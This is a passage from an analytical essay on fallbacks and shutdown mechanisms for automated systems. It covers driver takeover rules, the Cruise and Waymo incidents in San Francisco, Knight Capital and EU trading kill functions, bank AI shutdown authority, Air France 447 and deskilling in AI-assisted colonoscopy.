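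After a request, the driver can take over by holding the wheel and paying attention, both of which the car must detect. The driver counts as attentive when looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning the head mainly towards the driving task. The driver can also take over by steering hard enough, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by using an off switch designed to prevent accidental use and ensure that the driver is steering. After the handover, the car may not automatically start another function that steers or controls speed continuously, because this could leave the driver unsure what the car is still controlling. Automatic emergency braking stays on.

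These checks reduce the chance that the car gives up control before anyone has taken over. They cannot establish that the driver understands the situation, since a person can look at the road for a second without noticing that a lane is closed. The driver's authority is also limited, because the car may weaken or block the driver's steering or braking if it detects that this input would cause an imminent collision.

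If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. A car that can change lanes may move to the hard shoulder, while one that cannot will stop in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the car cannot move again without manual input.

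The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. This resembles the original Simplex rule that a person had to re-enable a controller after a failure, but here no one has to investigate first. A driver who slept through the request could restart the engine, fasten the seat belt and turn the system on again.

### How long drivers take

The ten-second minimum seems generous compared with most experimental results. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from a takeover request, or from an event on the road that required action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard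 deviation of 1.45 seconds.

Much of this variation comes from what drivers were doing and how much time they had. In studies that compared conditions directly, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, and having more time before the car reached its limit added 1.35 seconds. In the study with the longest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds, presumably because they saw no reason to hurry. Drivers also took over about one second faster the second time.

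Under *UN Regulation No. 157*, the car suspends entertainment on its own screens when it issues a takeover request, but this doesn't stop the driver from using a hand-held phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding hand-held activities wherever takeovers may be urgent.

The effect of traffic on takeover time is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when they had to consider other vehicles, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later analysis of 51 studies, associated heavier traffic with shorter times. Drivers in heavy traffic have more to look at but may also feel more pressure to act, and some experiments may have captured one effect more than the other.

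The average of 2.72 seconds, even with a little added, is a poor basis for a legal minimum because it shows little about the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds, and the other ten have fallen asleep and need 25 seconds. The average is still only 2.7 seconds, but a minimum of three seconds, or even ten, would be too short for the drivers who fell asleep. The researchers' standard deviation doesn't show how slow individual drivers can be either, because it measures the spread between group averages.

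The experiments probably also overstate how quickly drivers react. Researchers left participants who did not react out of the average. In the example, leaving out the ten sleeping drivers would lower the average to 2.5 seconds and hide the problem. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, although real drivers may go months without a request and lose practice at driving. Nearly all used simulators, and only five used a real car. People in a simulator face no real danger, though, so they may have less reason to hurry than drivers on a road.

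A fast takeover can also be unsafe. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A law that rewarded fast takeovers could encourage designs that startle drivers into acting before they know what is happening.

A better basis for a legal minimum would be the share of drivers who have still not taken over safely when time runs out. That share is hard to measure because the failures may be very rare. Zhang and colleagues say accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, or one takeover in 100,000, but the 129 studies together had fewer than 5,000 participants. They say their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe. However, one earlier review they summarise judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another judged 10 seconds adequate.

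The best defence of the ten-second rule is therefore that the car stops itself if the driver takes longer. Driver monitoring also helps because it can detect many sleeping drivers before a takeover is needed. Without these two measures, no fixed time would be long enough for every driver.

The UN's newer rules rely less on fixed numbers. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as No. 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation. *UN Regulation No. 157* came into force seven months after its adoption. At the same pace, No. 185 would come into force in January 2027.

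Under the new approach, a manufacturer must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. This suits fallbacks well because the manufacturer has to argue that the car is safe even with the slowest drivers, or with none. It also makes the authorities' job harder, since anyone can check whether a car waited ten seconds, but judging whether a stop will be safe requires imagining where the car might stop. Two events in San Francisco show this difficulty.

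### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an unoccupied driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over to the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

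Koopman reconstructs the sequence from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car's software classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over is usually sensible. One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. The car stopped the second time because one of its wheels was slipping against her legs, which put the system into a restricted mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

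Moving the car served little purpose. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb but did not detect this because of an error in its estimated location.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to the US road safety regulator agrees on the main point, stating that the company's software wrongly treated the impact as lateral and told the car to pull over instead of staying put. Cruise called the impact unavoidable in a statement about the investigation, but Koopman notes that, according to the investigation's own technical report, the car could have avoided any contact with her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

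Pulling over was the fallback, and the car did this much as its designers intended. In Simplex terms, the backup acted on a wrong measurement of the state. Stopping by the kerb is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but with a person under the car, the only safe choice was to stay still. No definition of a minimal risk condition can determine in advance whether pulling over will be safe, because the same manoeuvre can prevent injury in one case and cause it in another. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car.

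Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over, so they could not help in time. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, even if that meant blocking the road. He suspects that public anger led Cruise to design the car to pull over instead, since its stalled cars had repeatedly blocked traffic in San Francisco that year.

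Afterwards, Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. It recalled all 950 copies of its driverless system and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, ordinary road testing could easily have missed the problem.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise's first report to the federal regulator also left it out, although more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it by the time the company spoke to regulators and the press. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. Its chief executive later resigned, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

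### The Waymo cars that waited

Waymo's cars failed in almost the opposite way. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the city, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But when the software can't establish with enough confidence that it is safe to go, the car may send a remote worker a request for confirmation, and it waits for the reply. The worker only responds to the request, and the software keeps driving the car.

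Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in driverless cars, some lights went out as early as noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion.

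Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This figure overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights, because it includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic or delayed by other drivers. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, which San Francisco's officials put at up to 64.

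The sudden change at 5 pm is what one would expect from a queue. Suppose, in an invented example, that ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost immediately. If requests double to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next one to join will wait 15 minutes. Any shared team has some limit beyond which the queue keeps growing like this.

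A company can run a remote assistance service with far fewer workers than cars because the cars usually need help at different times. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, so they have to queue for help, and the fallback is weakest when the most cars need it. Drivers sitting in their own cars avoid this queue because each can take over without waiting for anyone else.

The surge also affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

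Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots, but this didn't clear the streets. The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that day, against six on the previous Saturday, and the largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 pm. A company can stop taking passengers at once, but its cars still have to reach a parking place or depot, and some of Waymo's probably had to cross more dark junctions on the way.

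Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand, while the city had records of at least four. The city thinks its count is too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also concedes that delays caused by the cars are hard to separate from those caused by the power cut.

To get a stopped car out of the way, firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. This works as a last resort, but it takes firefighters away from the emergency, and they may have to wait a long time first if the company's staff are overwhelmed.

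Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue of requests may have added to the delays caused by the shortage of staff. Some Waymo cars were blocking others, so the order in which workers answered requests mattered. He adds that more staff would not help if a power cut took down the wireless network and left the cars with no remote help, or if a car's software rejected every course the remote worker suggested.

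Waymo has since introduced an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Marking the area is likely to help in another power cut, but it removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution, so a worker is less likely to catch a car's mistake about a junction. It would also do little in an earthquake or a flood, when other kinds of requests could overwhelm the workers.

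At first Waymo treated the number of stops as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a conference before the state regulator on January 9, 2026, Waymo's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo released the figures three weeks later, but told the regulator that the event raised no safety issues for the new rules to address.

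San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to make companies prepare emergency plans, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises, with requirements that grow with fleet size. It also asked for data on where and how long cars stop. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), called for regulating the remote work itself.

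The case for planning is strong because a similar failure had happened before. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the December disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, the company also agreed with officials that driverless cars rely too much on emergency workers to move them.

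## Trading algorithms: a kill function required by law

Trading firms need to respond much faster than a remote worker who takes half a minute to answer a stalled robotaxi. On August 1, 2012, an order-routing program at the US broker Knight Capital made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, nearly all of them unwanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Senior staff saw that something was wrong when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for shutting the program down. Since 2018, EU law has required trading firms to have a "kill functionality" and a plan for what happens after they use it.

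### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The program, SMARS, was ordinary software rather than AI. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

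The old code, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was filled.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order that tells the router which code to run, and this flag had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the Power Peg code on all eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

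When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading on customer orders that had already been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into trades of more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own.

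Knight had some warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and lagged in heavy trading. It also had no link to the router, so exceeding the limit did not block orders.

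If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce that limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not put one on the router.

The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The SEC found that the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They could presumably have disconnected the router, but it handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would also have stopped valid orders. Without a rule, engineers had to decide whether to accept that disruption or keep looking for a fault they might be able to fix in another minute.

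### Why restoring the old software made things worse

In one attempt at a repair, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Restoring the last working version is a common response to a bad update, and these servers had run the old code without trouble a week earlier. But the orders still carried the reused flag, which now activated Power Peg on these seven servers too.

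The old code was dangerous only when it processed the new orders, which the new code handled correctly. At first this happened on one server, but removing the new code from the other seven made it happen on all eight.

An earlier version is therefore a safe fallback only if its inputs haven't changed or someone has tested it with the new ones. Power Peg would not have counted as a backup under the Simplex design, because nobody had verified it since the 2005 change. An AI provider that returns its customers to an older model could have the same problem if those customers have since connected new tools or widened the model's permissions.

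Disconnecting the router would have worked even if nobody knew the cause. Knight would still have held the unwanted positions it had already built up, but if they grew at an even rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion.

### What US law required

The SEC had adopted its market-access rule, rule 15c3-5, less than two years earlier. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with access to an exchange must reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control over these financial checks and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

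The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, but it does not mention a kill switch. The SEC found that Knight had breached this general duty partly because it gave staff too little guidance on responding to incidents. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market-access rule.

A general duty like this can cover failures that its drafters never thought of, but a firm may learn exactly which controls it needed only after an accident. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They had mostly checked that the existing controls worked, and had not asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

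### The EU's kill functionality

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The firm must be able to do this at one trading venue or at every venue it is connected to. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* gives January 3, 2018 as the date from which this text applies.

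The duty covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where the firm has them, clients. For every order it has sent, the firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible. This lets it cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place. *Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU's securities regulator ESMA, addresses whether a single button must cancel everything. It describes the result a firm must achieve, which is to cancel any or all outstanding orders at once.

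Cancelling orders does not stop the algorithm that sent them, which may send new ones a millisecond later. Cancellation would also have done little for Knight, because its orders were turning into trades almost as fast as the router sent them. The regulation therefore requires other controls alongside the kill functionality.

| When the control acts | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order leaves the firm | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Blocks or cancels orders outside the limits |
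| After a strategy has run a set number of times | Throttle | Disables the trading system until a designated employee re-enables it |
| After an order reaches the venue but before it trades | Kill functionality | Cancels any or all open orders |
| After a trade | Checks on the firm's actual exposure | Requires appropriate action, such as shutting down the algorithm or an orderly withdrawal from the market |

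The throttle is the control most likely to have saved Knight, because the eighth server was repeating one task endlessly. It also requires a person to switch the system on again, as the original Simplex design did.

The regulation requires each firm to write its own policy on using the kill functionality, and does not assign its use to any particular role. Compliance staff must have direct access to it or be able at all times to reach someone who does. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk-control team that does not report to that trader must both monitor the algorithm in real time, with alerts within five seconds. The second monitor is valuable because a trader may be reluctant to stop a strategy that has been making money.

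*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to have their own kill functionality, which cancels a firm's orders. Venues must use it when a member that is technically unable to delete its own orders asks them to, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a public authority has suspended a member's trading. Rule 15c3-5, by contrast, places its duties only on the broker.

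The EU rules also require a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions afterwards. Suppose an algorithm has bought €50 million of shares and is selling futures to protect the firm against a fall in their price. If somebody cancels every order when the algorithm has sold only half the futures, €25 million of the shares are left unprotected. A person then has to finish the hedge or sell the unprotected shares.

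Firms must test these arrangements every year. They must also check that their systems and controls can withstand twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. A similar test of Waymo's remote assistance might have revealed its bottleneck before the San Francisco power cut.

### A pause instead of a kill

During the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US shares and share futures plunged, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on an index of large US companies, trades on an exchange owned by CME Group. As its price fell, an automatic safeguard halted trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010) explained that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and credited those orders with the rally that followed.

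Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the inquiry's reports, including the main findings of September 30, 2010. The staff concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider their strategies and give algorithms time to reset, so that orderly trading can resume. Members of the regulators' joint advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news, according to *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* in the trade publication FOW.

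The timing supports the staff's conclusion, but this was a single event, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halt. CME also had an interest in crediting its own safeguard. The pause applied to futures, and many individual shares kept falling after futures began to recover.

A pause stops all firms from trading a product, including those whose systems are working, and leaves each firm in control of its own orders. A kill function cancels one firm's orders while the rest of the market keeps trading. A five-second pause would hardly have helped Knight, because its eighth server would have started sending orders again when the pause ended. Widespread use of kill functions during the Flash Crash might have made it worse, because prices were falling for lack of buyers and cancelling buy orders would have left even fewer.

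US futures regulation 38.255, quoted in the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), requires exchanges to have risk controls that include pausing or halting trading in conditions the exchange sets. In 2013 the CFTC also raised the idea of a kill switch that would cancel all of an automated system's working orders, according to *CFTC Issues Concept Release on Automated Trading* by FIA, a futures industry association.

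### Why trading orders suit a precise rule

Lawmakers could be this exact because orders are unusually easy to control. Each order is a separate message that a firm can count and trace to its source. Until someone trades against it, the firm can cancel it with nothing left to clean up. Every order also has to pass through the firm's connection to a venue, so a control there can stop it whichever program sent it. An inspector can test the system by asking the firm to cancel every order and counting how many remain.

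Most actions by other AI systems lack at least one of these properties. A hospital cannot cancel a bed transfer once the patient is in the lift, and reversing a software agent's emails and file changes requires special methods.

The EU's rule is also precise only about the ability to cancel orders. It doesn't specify how large a loss or how many strange orders require a firm to act, so the firm has to judge when trading has become disorderly. For orders that have already become trades, the regulation calls only for "alternative arrangements".

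### Who may stop a bank's AI

Banks also use AI to decide on loans and detect fraud, and stopping these systems is more complicated than cancelling an order. If a bank turns off the model that screens card payments, it has to let payments through unchecked, hold them all, or screen them some other way. If it turns off a lending model, applicants have to wait until staff can decide by hand.

Duffus and May (2026) write in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that few banks can say who has the authority to stop a faulty AI system. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks and so benefits if banks feel unprepared. They cite the company's survey of 230 US banking professionals, in which about 72 per cent named either reporting AI failures to regulators or kill switch procedures as the area where they felt least prepared.

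The trade newspaper American Banker made a stronger claim in its headline for Crosman (2026), *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The 72 per cent are survey respondents rather than banks, and a respondent can feel least prepared in an area where the bank does have a procedure. The figure also combines two answers, so it would be the same if 40 per cent had named reporting and 32 per cent the kill switch. The survey is evidence that many bankers are worried, but it cannot show how many banks lack a kill switch.

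Duffus and May's argument about fallbacks is stronger than their figures, and it resembles the forum proposal's. They write that without a fallback, the kill switch may exist "only on paper". They advise banks to prepare manual processing, simple fallback rules, a reduced service or another system, and to test the plan in advance.

US federal rules do little to fill the gap. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. Duffus and May note that the new text is not binding and leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. In an opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) points out that banks remain responsible for managing the risks of this technology themselves. Harker (2026) argues in another opinion article,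 *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

Trade-press reports show that officials disagree about how to regulate AI in finance. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September. State bank supervisors, who oversee about 79 per cent of US banks, have published questions that examiners may ask about AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In October, *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that US and European regulators were also looking at whether banks could recover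 from serious disruption. The EU AI Act goes further for some systems by giving deployers a duty to suspend their use.

Some officials doubt that a person needs to approve each decision. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that overall accountability matters more, according to a trade press report, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). Their view is reasonable for a model that makes thousands of decisions a day, since nobody could review them all carefully, but the accountable person still needs a way to stop the model.

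That person often does not have one, because banks generally buy their AI from outside suppliers. Duffus and May warn that a named owner inside the bank has no real authority unless the supplier's contract grants it, and that older software contracts typically do not. They recommend terms such as prompt notice of incidents and of changes to the model. A bank would also need the supplier to act quickly on an instruction to stop. If a model decides ten loan applications a minute and the supplier takes an hour to respond, the model will decide 600 more applications after the bank has chosen to turn it off.

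## People as the fallback: Air France 447 and colonoscopy without AI

A bank that turns off its lending model falls back on loan officers, and a hospital that turns off its bed scheduler falls back on a nurse. These people may have the controls and the right to use them but still be unable to do the work.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot, which was conventional software rather than AI, had disconnected four minutes and 23 seconds earlier. The engines and control surfaces still worked normally, and two qualified pilots were in the cockpit.

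### Four minutes over the Atlantic

According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure an aircraft's airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, and one of the two copilots took the controls.

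| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again |
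| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

This was a fast takeover by the standard of the driving experiments, which timed only the first reaction. The task was also fairly simple at first. The pilots had to hold a suitable pitch and thrust, and make small corrections to keep the wings level in the turbulence. Instead, the copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the copilot mostly kept it up.

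The pilots had to take over when their information was at its worst, because the fault that disconnected the autopilot had also corrupted the speed readings they needed to fly without it. This is the shared-sensor problem that Simplex engineers try to rule out. The cockpit screen listed the consequences of the fault but not its cause. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The aircraft had also lost its automatic stall protection, which left less room for error than the pilots were used to.

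The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it. Raising the nose could silence the warning, while lowering it, which was the correct action, could bring the warning back and seem to make things worse.

Bad information was only part of the problem. The speed displays agreed again after about a minute, before the stall disrupted them, and neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. They had already lost track of what the aircraft was doing. The captain was in an even worse position when he returned, because he had missed the first minute and a half and the copilots hardly had time to explain it. The BEA concluded that by about two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, only an extremely determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered the aircraft.

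The copilots had 6,547 and 2,936 flying hours, but neither had trained in manual flying at high altitude. A few months before the accident, both had practised handling a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator, but the exercise produced none of the messages that filled the screen over the Atlantic. They had practised stalls at low altitude, knowing the warning was coming.

The investigators found that in earlier incidents, other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had not used the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning had thought it was irrelevant. Those flights landed safely, which hid the fact that crews weren't using the fallback. Airbus, Air France and the aviation authorities had considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no crew had strayed far from its flight path.

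### Automation bias and skill decay

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output, and skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Both can make a person a poor fallback, but at different times. A nurse with automation bias accepts a bad bed assignment because the system is usually right, and so never takes control. A nurse whose skills have decayed may spot the mistake and take control promptly, but then assign beds badly.

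Switching the system off ends automation bias towards it immediately, but exposes any skill decay. Researchers measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it, and skill decay by taking the advice away and comparing people's work with what they could do before they had it. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight mentions automation bias by name, but not skill decay.

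Air France 447 involved some automation bias and a problem related to skill decay. The copilot at the controls probably followed guidance bars on his display that at times indicated he should raise the nose. But he and his colleague may also have shown undue distrust of a machine by dismissing a correct stall warning. They had no training in flying manually at high altitude, so they could hardly have lost that skill through lack of practice.

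*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats automation bias and loss of skill as separate risks. In the studies it covers, people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Wrong advice misled even doctors who had been trained in AI literacy, so a short course may not be enough to prevent automation bias. The review relies on a single study from Poland for its evidence on loss of skill.

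### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the large bowel. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a separate trial, the centres used it on some dates and switched it off on others, so the researchers could compare 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 examinations without AI from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after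 the introduction, to give the doctors time to adjust to the AI.

In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. However, the size of the fall is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

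The most serious objection is that the centres' caseload rose at the same time. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, against 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra work alone might have tired or hurried the doctors. He also doubted that doctors who averaged over 27 years' experience could lose a real skill in three months, and suggested they may only have changed their habits.

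The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be chance, because more ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones.

The results from the days with AI give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If nothing else had changed in Poland, doctors using AI should have reached about 36.5 per cent. They reached 25.3 per cent, which is lower than before they had any AI. Something seems to have reduced detection both with and without AI. The cause could be a change in patients or workload, or a loss of skill if doctors had become less careful even with the AI on. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier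 trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them did worse than usual when it was off.

It is also unclear how much harm the fall would do. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about six per 100 examinations, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a polyp of at least 5 mm was found. Such polyps are quicker to record than laboratory-confirmed adenomas, but counting them is less well tested as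 a measure of quality.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, in which case removing it would have affected them little.

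*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes another reassuring study, from Japan, which followed 53 endoscopists over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, so AI could have slowed their progress without causing a visible decline.

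The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits, since doctors who expect a machine to mark growths may search the screen less carefully.

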